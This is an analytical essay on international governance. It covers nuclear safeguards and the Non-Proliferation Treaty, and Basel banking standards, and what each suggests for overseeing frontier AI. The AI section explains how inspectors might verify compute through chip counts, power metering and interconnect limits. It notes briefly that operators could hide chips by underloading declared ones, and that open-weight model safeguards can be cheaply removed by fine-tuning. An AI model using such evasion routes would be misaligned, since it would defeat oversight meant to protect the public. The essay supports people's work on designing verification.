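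Slow drafting had little to do with the failure. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a system of national reports and inspections much like the one most countries accepted two decades later, except that it would also have covered the superpowers. The United States and its allies rejected it as inadequate. The UN commission gave up in 1949, after 200 sessions.

Two of the US government's leading scientific advisers had expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, and many other officials assumed the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to catch up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

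### An agency that asked little of its members

President Eisenhower proposed a more modest approach in his Atoms for Peace speech in December 1953. The nuclear powers would give uranium and plutonium to an international agency, which would distribute them for peaceful uses. This was supposed to shrink the superpowers' stocks until neither could destroy the other in a surprise attack. Fischer writes in *Looking back* that Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind for the agency, and that none was likely to be achieved soon when the agency began work in 1957. The American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads to 18,700 during Eisenhower's presidency.

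Negotiators got the IAEA started by asking little of the states that joined. A member had to pay its share of the budget, but it had to accept inspections only if it received nuclear help through the agency. The Soviet Union at first dismissed the idea of an agency but joined the talks in 1955. Early the next year, twelve countries finished the statute in eight weeks, working from a draft that eight of them had prepared. They gave most of the power to a small Board of Governors, which could approve inspection systems and report violations directly to the UN Security Council. Later reforms could therefore go through the Board without a new founding treaty.

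Inspections took longer because members disagreed about whether to have them. They were part of safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection for checking that nuclear material does not go into weapons. In 1958 India, with Soviet support, proposed that the agency delay setting up a safeguards division, but the Board rejected the proposal by 17 votes to 6. The Board approved the first safeguards rules in January 1961, for small reactors only. Inspectors had to give at least a week's notice, and a government could refuse any individual inspector.

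The pace picked up in June 1963, when the Soviet delegate surprised the Board by supporting stronger safeguards. Fischer thinks the main cause was Soviet concern about West Germany's growing nuclear programme. Over the next five years the agency extended its rules to reactors of every size, plants that make fuel, and plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. The United States also began insisting that countries buying its reactors and fuel accept IAEA inspectors in place of American ones. Nearly all objected, but they had few other suppliers.

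### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The two superpowers now shared an interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else, and in 1968 they opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature. It divides states into those that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) and all others. The others promise never to acquire nuclear explosives. They also promise to place all their peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, whereas earlier safeguards had covered only particular plants or shipments. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

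The Non-Proliferation Treaty required states that had already ratified it to start negotiating a safeguards agreement within 180 days of its entry into force and to finish within another 18 months. The IAEA's Board opened a committee to every member state, and 48 took part. They agreed on a model text in nine months, although the industrial countries without nuclear weapons wanted lighter inspections than the superpowers did. Experts had been studying since 1967 how to track material through a whole country's nuclear industry, and the IAEA's staff had already written a draft and tried it out in talks with Finland.

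Putting the text into effect in the main industrial countries took far longer. West Germany and its European partners already had their own inspectors under Euratom, the European nuclear community, and wanted the IAEA only to spot-check Euratom's work. Japan insisted on terms as good as Europe's. The Europeans and Japan held back ratification until they knew what inspections they would face, which gave them considerable leverage. The IAEA agreed to special arrangements that it justified on technical grounds, an explanation Fischer calls "a convenient fiction". Inspections under the agreements could not begin until 1977.

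### How safeguards work

A state first declares all the nuclear material it holds and describes the design of each plant, so that the IAEA can decide where to measure. It must also tell the agency about a new plant as soon as it decides to build one.

The plant's operator then keeps accounts, much as a bank does. The IAEA divides nuclear sites into areas and checks whether the material in each one adds up over a period:

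unaccounted for = opening stock + material received − material removed − closing stock

Suppose an area starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 30 kg and ships out 25 kg. It should then hold 105 kg. If measurements show 104.6 kg, 0.4 kg is unaccounted for, and the agency has to judge whether measurement error could explain the gap. Sealed fuel rods are easy to count, but liquids and powders are hard to measure exactly. In a trial at an American reprocessing plant in 1967, inspectors could not account for just under 0.3% of the uranium that passed through. The same percentage at a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year would be 24 kg, enough for about three bombs.

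Inspectors check the accounts independently. They count and weigh items, take samples, and use seals and cameras to check whether anyone has moved material between visits. They can't measure everything, so they choose samples that give them a 90% chance of detecting a theft where they want high assurance and a 20% chance where they need less. They usually keep the risk of a false alarm at or below 5%. If a discrepancy has no innocent explanation, the case can go to the Board and from there to the Security Council.

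Inspectors use two numbers in this work. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. A "timeliness goal" is the longest time that should pass before inspectors detect the sudden removal of that amount. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary links the timeliness goal to the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon.

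| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from most other forms | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

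Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Used fuel gives inspectors more time because a state must first separate the plutonium from intensely radioactive waste. Low-enriched uranium gives them the most time because it needs further enrichment. The agency assumes, pessimistically, that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs for a weapon. The main step left is then making the metal parts, so inspectors have to visit often enough to notice before the state finishes them.

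The IAEA's detection goal matches manufacturing time less closely for the most dangerous material. A state could shape plutonium metal into weapon parts in ten days, but the goal allows a month. The quantities of material used in the goals may also be too high. They come from a UN study of the mid-1960s, and Fischer reports that many people believe a moderately advanced country could now make a bomb with less. The IAEA kept the same quantities and manufacturing times in its 2022 glossary. Lower quantities would require more inspections everywhere, which the agency's members would have to pay for.

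### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the treaty and accepted inspections, but from about 1981 it ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear programme. The IAEA learned how large the secret programme was only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the Security Council gave inspectors unrestricted access to the country. They found three separate efforts to enrich uranium and another to design a bomb. French and other estimates put Iraq's spending at perhaps the equivalent of ten billion dollars. The head of the UN's weapons commission for Iraq thought the country could have had enough material for a bomb within 12 to 18 months, though a group of weapon designers later estimated that a first crude weapon would have taken at least three years.

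The inspectors had checked the material Iraq declared, and after the war they found all of it untouched. Visiting more often would not have exposed the secret plants, because inspectors normally went only to places the state had listed. At Iraq's main research centre, they visited the reactors, but a high bank of earth blocked their view of much of the weapons work.

Inspections were also too infrequent. Iraq kept its highly enriched uranium at two reactors, each holding less than a significant quantity. The IAEA scheduled inspections for each reactor separately, so it visited only twice a year, even though the combined stock was enough for a weapon. During the crisis over Kuwait, Iraq planned to seize the fuel just after an inspection and build a single bomb before the next. The plan was probably impractical, but the combined stock would have justified at least four visits a year, which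 would have left Iraq less time to attempt it.

The agency already had the legal power to demand a "special inspection" anywhere in a country. It had never used this power at an undeclared site, because it didn't know where to look and governments had been unwilling to share their intelligence. Hans Blix, its director general, told the Board in July 1991 that to uncover a hidden programme, inspectors needed information about suspicious sites, a right to enter them at short notice, and the backing of the Security Council.

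Some reforms needed no new law, such as taking environmental samples at sites that inspectors could already enter. The agency grouped the rest in Programme 93+2, so named because it began in 1993 and was meant to take two years, though it took four. The programme produced the Model Additional Protocol, which requires a state to declare much more, including its uranium mines, and lets inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024), in *Safeguards Culture*, judge the changes since 1991 to be the most significant in the history of the safeguards system.

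Each state decides whether to accept the protocol. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, it was in force in 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. For 75 of those 137, the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. So 27 years after the Board approved the protocol in response to Iraq, 45 states with comprehensive agreements did not have it in force. States can also stop applying it, as Iran did in 2021 after starting in 2016.

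### North Korea and the states outside the treaty

Inspectors detected North Korea's cheating early, but it built a bomb anyway. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992, almost five years late. It then declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single operation. Within months, the IAEA's chemical analysis showed that there had been several operations, and American satellite images revealed two undeclared sites that looked like stores for nuclear waste. Blix demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused and gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty.

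The Board referred the case to the Security Council within three weeks. The Council, with China abstaining, only invited North Korea to comply. A deal with the United States froze the known plutonium programme from 1994, but it collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. The Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024), in a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the IAEA, *Inspectors for Peace*, stresses that the agency cannot stop or punish a state that breaks the rules. Enforcement depends on the great powers, which agreed about Iraq in 1991 but not about North Korea in 1993.

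India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, six years after the treaty opened for signature. Safeguards in these countries cover only particular plants and materials.

Despite these failures, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. South Africa dismantled its six bombs, and Argentina and Brazil opened their programmes to inspection after years of refusal.

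It is hard to say how much of this is due to the treaty. Fischer estimated in the 1990s that 40 to 50 countries had the technical ability to make a simple bomb, and thought most held back for political reasons, such as protection by a nuclear-armed ally. Safeguards probably helped in a more limited way. A government can give up the bomb more easily if it has some assurance that its neighbours have done the same, and inspections provide that assurance, at least for declared material.

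### Two quick responses to accidents

Nuclear governance succeeded most quickly on safety. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within about two months, American power companies decided they needed an organisation to help one another run reactors safely, and by December they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its chairman, William Lee, told federal regulators that the industry had mistaken compliance with regulations for safety (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, transcript of *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980).

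The companies could act quickly because they had an existing trade association and experienced staff to draw on. According to a National Academies volume, a committee under the association recommended the institute, and utilities lent it staff. The companies also had a common interest, since an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. After nine months they had set up the organisation, but it was not yet a working inspectorate. In March 1980 INPO had a budget of $11 million and 36 staff, 11 of them on loan, and was carrying out only trial evaluations of plants. It planned to decide which companies could buy insurance against the cost of replacement power after an accident, which would let it put pressure on careless operators.

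In the American Nuclear Society interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's representative called the industry's improvement over 40 years "pretty remarkable" but gave most of the credit to the power companies. This is an insider's opinion, and INPO's effect is hard to separate from that of the federal regulator, which kept its legal powers and tightened its own rules after the accident.

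Chernobyl led to an even faster international response. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and other governments first learned of it two days later, when instruments in Sweden detected radiation. Within weeks, the IAEA's Board approved work on a treaty. Experts drafted the Early Notification Convention in July and August, and the agency's members adopted it on 26 September, along with a second convention on emergency assistance. Fischer calls this "a speed record" for agreements between governments. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), and it took effect on 27 October. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

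Fear was plainly one cause of this speed. Before the accidents, the IAEA had tried for years to set up a system for reporting incidents at power plants, but met resistance because the information was confidential and could embarrass manufacturers. Fear alone was not enough, though. Governments were just as frightened in 1946, but each superpower saw the other's plan as a way to leave it weaker. After Chernobyl, every government wanted to be warned of any future radioactive cloud, and none gave up a military advantage by promising to report one.

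The convention was also narrow. It requires a state to report an accident that could spread radiation across a border, but does not cover how to build or run a reactor. Governments did not adopt a treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports instead of on inspectors.

Existing institutions also saved time. In 1986 the IAEA had a Board that could start work at once, a staff that could organise the drafting, and non-binding guidelines from the previous year on reporting accidents. The 1970 committee had similar advantages, along with a deadline in the treaty. Atoms for Peace had none of these, and more than eight years passed between Eisenhower's speech and the first inspection.

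## How far do the nuclear lessons apply to AI?

Writers on AI have drawn on nuclear history for about a decade. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 of their works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). She searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for articles and reports in English, and followed up their references. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI, made recommendations, and engaged with a nuclear case or theory.

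Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address. Some deal with the early years of a transformative technology. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and concludes that nobody should postpone AI safety research in the belief that a leading project can keep its methods secret. Others apply nuclear strategy to international security. One proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", is based on the assumption that a state would not race for superintelligence if rivals could sabotage its data centres. The rest cover international institutions, often modelled on the IAEA, and domestic safety rules, such as requiring developers to prove that certain risks stay below a set level.

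Her main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Deterrence theory gives writers precise terms for rivalry between states, and the failures of nuclear diplomacy show them what to avoid. The plans of 1946 also make very ambitious ideas, such as an international monopoly over computing power, respectable to discuss. Her selection partly favours this result, because it excluded short critiques that did not work through a nuclear case. Helping writers think is also an undemanding standard. Most of the analyses she reviewed that consider an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits.

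### Proposals for an AI version of the IAEA

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman and two co-founders argued that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for AI far more capable than people. For any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, an international authority could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed a model. Projects below the threshold would need no licence. Altman and his co-founders suggested that companies adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily and that individual countries follow. They hoped that tracking computing power and electricity would make it workable.

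Altman returned to the idea at a summit in India in February 2026. According to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he said such a body would need to "rapidly respond" to changing circumstances. He proposed a version to G7 leaders in June and set it out in the Financial Times in July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the forum would set standards, analyse risks impartially, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes it as a body that would certify countries, companies and safety standards, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage.

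American reactor sales are a good precedent for that leverage, because they brought IAEA inspectors into reluctant countries in the 1960s. A country that wants AI today has more choice than those countries had, including models that anyone can download. Altman's bargain would therefore work best while the newest models were much better than the downloadable ones.

### Chips and fissile material

Inspectors need something physical to inspect, and for AI the usual candidate is the advanced chips on which developers train and run their models. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, mostly reject the nuclear comparison but accept this part of it. Few countries can supply the enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb, or the large numbers of specialised chips needed for a frontier model. By their count, the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's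 computing power for AI.

The supply chain for the best chips is also narrow. Nvidia dominates their design, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them using machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists what inspectors could check at a data centre. They could look for signs of tampering and, if each chip carried a unique identifier, count the chips and confirm that they are the declared ones. They could also compare the site's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. For example, 100,000 declared chips that need 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, should draw 140 megawatts at full load. If the meter shows 154, the extra 14 megawatts could be running 10,000 undeclared chips. This comparison is much like the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep for plutonium, and it has a similar weakness.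 Power use varies with the chips' workload, so an operator could hide extra chips by running the declared ones below full load.

Inspectors cannot tell what chips are being used for just by counting them. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let existing services such as ChatGPT continue but forbid large training runs. To tell the two apart, its monitoring body could limit the speed of the connections between chips, since large training runs need chips to exchange data constantly. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the monitors could not verify.

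The nuclear comparison is weakest on setting thresholds. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, makes this point in a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The IAEA can use physics to estimate roughly how much plutonium a bomb requires. No one can similarly estimate how much computing power a dangerous AI ability requires, because data, training methods and model design also matter a great deal. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed every year, it would be as if the IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium fell from 8 kg to 1 kg in three years. Inspectors would have to cover many more sites each time it fell.

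### How much the differences matter

Falling costs also make chip controls less effective. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that AI has no input that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium. Smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite US export controls, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make equivalents. If slightly older open models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, a state has less reason to acquire restricted chips.

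Despite these limits, chip controls can still be useful. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls buy time before competitors catch up. The most capable models have also tended to need big clusters first, even if cheaper copies follow, so controls could still give governments time to test a new ability and prepare for it. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that a nuclear-style structure may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources and depends on physical assets that officials can monitor. For AI that is risky but easy to obtain, Vermeer points to the governance of genetic engineering. The same dangerous ability could move from the first category to the second within a few years of its discovery, and an AI inspectorate would then no longer be able to control it.

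A more serious problem is that software is easy to copy. Klyman and Piliero observe that moving reactors, centrifuges and scientists across a border is hard to hide, whereas an open-weight model spreads freely. Anyone with a copy can also remove its safeguards cheaply with some further training. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) adds that nuclear materials leave traces that inspectors can detect in tiny amounts, but software leaves nothing comparable.

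These critics are right about finished models, but their argument has less force against inspecting training, which takes place on a large cluster before anyone else has a copy of the model. Governments could not keep the physics of the bomb secret for long either, so they concentrated on the materials. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to do most of its work before release, and developers would have to guard the trained model closely afterwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a data centre secure enough to prevent chip theft may still be far from secure enough to protect a model.

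Private companies lead AI development, whereas states have always controlled the material in nuclear weapons programmes. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models from firms in 2023 and two from governments. A treaty can still reach private developers by binding the state, which then binds its companies. The Outer Space Treaty, which Klyman and Piliero recommend as a model, already makes states responsible for what their firms do in space. The IAEA also inspects commercial plants. Firms in West Germany and Japan worried about industrial espionage by its inspectors, and its model agreement of 1971 requires the agency to protect commercial secrets. An AI developer's trade secrets are probably harder to protect, though, because an inspector who learned a training method could take it away in their notes.

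AI's general usefulness makes it hard to write a rule for inspectors to enforce. The same AI model can help a chemist design a medicine and a terrorist design a nerve agent, whereas a nuclear power station can run without highly enriched uranium or plutonium separation. Even so, the line between peaceful and military nuclear technology is less clear than Klyman and Piliero claim. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and France separates plutonium to make reactor fuel. But nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is, and AI inspectors have no equally informative measurement.

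Horowitz and Kahn add that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could ask most states to forgo nuclear weapons entirely. An AI treaty would have to limit how advanced a state's AI could be, because no government would agree to have none, and every state near the limit would have a reason to argue for a higher one.

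Critics in 2023 also doubted that the danger was real enough for governments to act on. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued that states act together only once they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible, and that nobody had yet established how AI could destroy the world. Afina and Lewis saw no hard scientific evidence of catastrophic risk, and thought such fears distracted from the harm AI was already doing to vulnerable groups.

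The evidence has changed since then. The break-ins by AI agents and the attack plans from chatbots in 2026 do not show that AI could end humanity, but governments may not need to agree on that to reach a treaty. After Chernobyl, a shared wish for warnings was enough. Stewart's point remains a strong objection to an agency with powers to shut down data centres, because governments would need to agree on a much graver danger to create one.

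### Why the superpowers agreed in 1968

In a 2025 RAND report, summarised by Hatz, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues explain the timing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty by the balance of power. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as a way to make that advantage permanent. By the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other. Neither could win by racing ahead, and both stood to lose if more countries acquired the bomb, so they had a common interest in stopping its spread. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will make a comparable agreement on AI until they agree on what stability would mean and why restraint would benefit them all.

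This explanation fits the nuclear dates well, although it rests on one case. Soviet concern about West Germany was also important, so mutual vulnerability may have been necessary but not sufficient. The equivalent for AI is unclear. The United States and China could each fear AI-assisted attacks by criminals or smaller states, which would give them a reason to limit the spread of dangerous models even while they compete. Their talks in 2026 have so far produced only general statements.

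The argument counts against Altman's forum as proposed. After the G7 lunch, an OpenAI official told reporters that the idea was for "different democratic countries" to work together, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). China would presumably see a US-led club that rations access to American models much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. The club might still set useful standards for its members, but the IAEA's safeguards gained pace only once the Soviet Union backed them.

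Inspections would probably come late even if the rivals agreed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes trial audits of only the largest clusters as the fifth phase of its plan. It calls inspections a long-term goal and notes that the IAEA needed 13 years to reach its model agreement. *Going Nuclear?* (Backovsky and Bryson, 2023) defends the nuclear regime as one of the great successes of technology governance, but concedes that AI governance cannot be delayed by the 12 years that separated Hiroshima from the founding of the IAEA.

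For this reason some critics prefer to limit what states do with AI rather than the technology itself. Klyman and Piliero cite an agreement that restricted how the American and Soviet navies behaved at sea without limiting their ships, and suggest that governments could likewise notify one another of dangerous incidents or the start of large training runs. Such rules should outlast limits on the technology, but they are hard to enforce. In 2015 China and the United States promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, and within three years American officials accused China of breaking the promise. Horowitz and Kahn recommend using existing standards bodies and treaties, including the Convention on the Law of the Sea, though that treaty took about 21 years to make.

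More than 60 specialists who met in Washington in February 2026 reached a similar view. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they doubted anyone could create a full AI equivalent of the non-proliferation regime and favoured small agreements that could grow over time.

### How often would inspectors have to look?

No agency has set a timeliness goal for AI, so the figures below are inferred from the IAEA's nuclear rule, which is based on the time a state would need to make weapon parts.

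For AI, the nearest equivalent to that time is the length of a secret training run. If a run needs C operations, and a cluster has N chips that each perform r useful operations per second, the run takes

t = C / (N × r)

The table assumes that r is 4 × 10¹⁴, roughly what Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, achieves in practice.

| Chips in the cluster | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
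|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 3 days |

Real runs take longer, because very large clusters waste some of their capacity and developers need time for experiments and later stages of training, though newer chips shorten the times. A monthly visit, the IAEA's goal for plutonium, would still be too infrequent for the largest clusters. An operator could also switch from permitted work to forbidden training without moving any chips, so seals on the doors would not help. Inspectors would need instruments that monitor power and network traffic continuously. The IAEA already does something similar with more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

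Inspectors would also have to test the models that developers declare. If the time horizon doubles every 109 days, it grows by 25% in about 35 days. An authority that wanted to keep its measurements from falling further behind than that would have to test the leading models about once a month. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a single model, so the authority would be testing almost constantly and would need a large staff to cover several developers at once.

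No inspection schedule would deal with a stolen model. A state needs weeks to shape plutonium for a weapon, which gives inspectors time to detect the diversion, but a thief with a copy of a model and enough chips to run it could use it the same day. For finished models, an agency would have to rely on the developer's security and check that security before any theft.

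## How has global financial regulation coped with fast-changing markets?

National bank regulators agree on common standards that are not legally binding, each country writes them into its own law, and the regulators then review one another. This soft law has shaped the rules for the world's largest banks since 1988. Unlike nuclear regulation, it has no equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and no international inspectors. Financial products, like frontier AI, come from private firms, which can move them to another country or legal form within weeks.

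### Coordination without a treaty

On 26 June 1974, German officials closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on foreign exchange. Other banks had already paid it German marks that day but never received the dollars they were due in New York. By the end of the year, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten rich industrial countries had set up what is now the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Its first agreement, in 1975, divided responsibility for banks' foreign branches between home and host countries, so that no branch would escape supervision. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*, the Committee now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions.

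Members of the Basel Committee promise to apply its standards in full to their internationally active banks, but a country that breaks the promise faces no formal penalty. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 group of large economies created in April 2009, coordinates policy across banks, insurers and markets. It brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, and its decisions do not bind them either.

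The need for access to foreign markets can lead countries to adopt common rules without a treaty. In January 1987, with wider talks on bank capital making little progress, the United States and Britain announced a joint standard. This gave Japan and other countries a strong reason to agree to an international standard, since their banks wanted to keep operating in New York and London. The Basel Committee published a proposal that December, and central bank governors approved the first Basel accord in July 1988.

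### What a capital ratio measures

The Basel standards centre on capital, the money that a bank's owners lose before its depositors lose anything. Basel I set this minimum:

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

The weights are meant to reflect risk, so a bank needs less capital for a safe government bond than for a business loan. The table shows a bank with $100 million in each of three kinds of asset. The right-hand columns use lower weights, like those a bank might get from its own risk models.

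| Asset | Basel I weight | Weighted amount | Weight from the bank's models | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 0% | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| Home mortgages | 50% | $50 million | 20% | $20 million |
| Business loans | 100% | $100 million | 60% | $60 million |
| Total | | $150 million | | $80 million |
| Minimum capital (8%) | | $12 million | | $6.4 million |

Basel II, published in 2004, let large banks use such models for their loans if their supervisors approved. A bank estimates how likely a borrower is to default within a year and what share of the loan it would lose in a default. A formula in the standard turns these estimates into a weight, which is meant to ensure the bank has enough capital to survive all but the worst year in a thousand. For a mortgage on which the bank would lose a quarter of the loan, a 1% chance of default gives a weight of about 31%. If the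 bank estimates 0.5% instead, the weight falls to just under 20%.

Letting banks use their own risk models offered a way around slow rulemaking. A bank could update its estimates as its markets changed, whereas the Basel Committee had taken almost six years to prepare Basel II. Several American states now take a similar approach by letting AI developers write their own safety frameworks.

Banks gain from low estimates of risk. In a test the Basel Committee reported in 2013, 32 large banks assessed the same hypothetical loans. Differences in modelling alone could have moved an outlying bank's capital ratio from 10% to 8% or 12%. The economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig later found that German loans under the model-based rules defaulted more often than the banks' models predicted. The banks had charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their lending staff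 knew about the risk.

In 2017 the Committee agreed that a bank's modelled total may not fall below 72.5% of the total under the standard weights. In the example, this floor would raise the minimum capital from $6.4 million to $8.7 million. Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026) describes a plan by American regulators to go further and replace the two calculations the largest banks must make with one based on standardised methods.

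### Agreement takes years, application takes longer

| Standard | Proposal | Agreement | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | December 1987 | July 1988 | By the end of 1992 |
| Basel II | June 1999 | June 2004 | End of 2006, a year later for the most advanced models |
| Basel III, first part | December 2009 | December 2010 | In stages, 2013 to 2019 |
| Basel III, final part | From December 2014 | December 2017 | January 2022, later postponed to 2023 |

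The first part of Basel III was quick because the 2008 crisis had just shown how little capital banks had. It raised the minimum capital requirement and required banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to last through 30 days of stress. The final part dealt mainly with how banks measure risk, and progress was harder because memories of the crisis were fading.

None of the three main Western jurisdictions met the 2023 date. The EU has applied most of the final part since January 2025 but has postponed the rules on trading risk to January 2027. Britain also plans to start in January 2027, with the rules on banks' own trading models following a year later. Each has watched the others, because a bank that faces stricter rules than its foreign rivals has higher costs.

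The United States has taken the longest. Its regulators proposed rules in 2023 that went well beyond the Basel text, and Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) attributes their failure to opposition from Congress, the banks and governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Regulators made a new proposal in March 2026. The Federal Reserve expects it and two related proposals to reduce the capital in the banking system modestly, according to its *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026). Officials put the reduction at $20 to $21 billion, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. The Federal Reserve's board approved the proposals six to one. Michael Barr, who had led the 2023 attempt as the Fed's head of supervision, voted against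 them and called the cuts "unnecessary and unwise".

The US Basel III proposal gave banks no deadline for complying, which made it hard for their risk teams to get money for the work (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reported on 1 December that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, expected a final vote that month, which would come nine years after the international agreement.

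### Do countries comply?

Formal compliance has been good for a system without penalties. Virtually every country with internationally active banks adopted Basel I, including many that had no say in writing it. In 2012 the Basel Committee began peer reviews, in which supervisors from other members compare a country's rules with the standard, clause by clause. By 2016 it had reviewed every member's capital rules, and the Bank for International Settlements notes that many members corrected their rules during the reviews.

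The reviews have less effect on a large member that has decided to keep its own rules. In 2014 the reviewers judged the EU "materially non-compliant", partly because it exempted banks' derivative trades with industrial companies, pension funds and governments from a capital charge. The EU disagreed, and its latest banking law still contains the exemption. A small country would probably have found the verdict harder to ignore.

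Adopting a rule also doesn't guarantee that supervisors will enforce it. The political scientist Andrew Walter studied Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand after the 1997 Asian financial crisis. He found a good deal of "mock compliance", in which governments adopted international standards under outside pressure while banks and officials often carried on as before. Peer reviewers who compare legal texts may miss this. A similar review of AI laws would have to look at how regulators test models in practice.

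### How risk moved before 2008

Basel II arrived too late to be the main cause of the financial crisis, though it is often blamed for it. European banks adopted its most advanced methods only in 2008, and American banks had not yet switched to it. Banks had spent most of the previous decade finding ways around Basel I, whose few broad risk categories made regulatory arbitrage easy.

Banks could reduce their required capital by buying credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller promises to pay if a borrower defaults. A bank with a $100 million business loan needed $8 million of capital. If it bought protection from another bank, it could use the 20% weight for claims on banks and hold only $1.6 million, even though the loan was still on its books. At the end of 2007, the American insurance group AIG had $527 billion of swaps on supposedly very safe portfolios. AIG reported that $379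 billion of these were with buyers, mostly European banks, that wanted to reduce their required capital. The swaps that nearly bankrupted AIG were a smaller group tied to mortgage securities.

The market for credit default swaps, measured by the amount of debt insured, grew from under $1 trillion in 2001 to about $60 trillion by the end of 2007. American regulators could do little about it because Congress had exempted most such contracts from their oversight in 2000. In September 2009, G20 leaders agreed that standard derivatives should go through clearing houses by the end of 2012. Clearing houses stand between buyer and seller and collect collateral from both. The EU's first clearing requirement took effect in June 2016.

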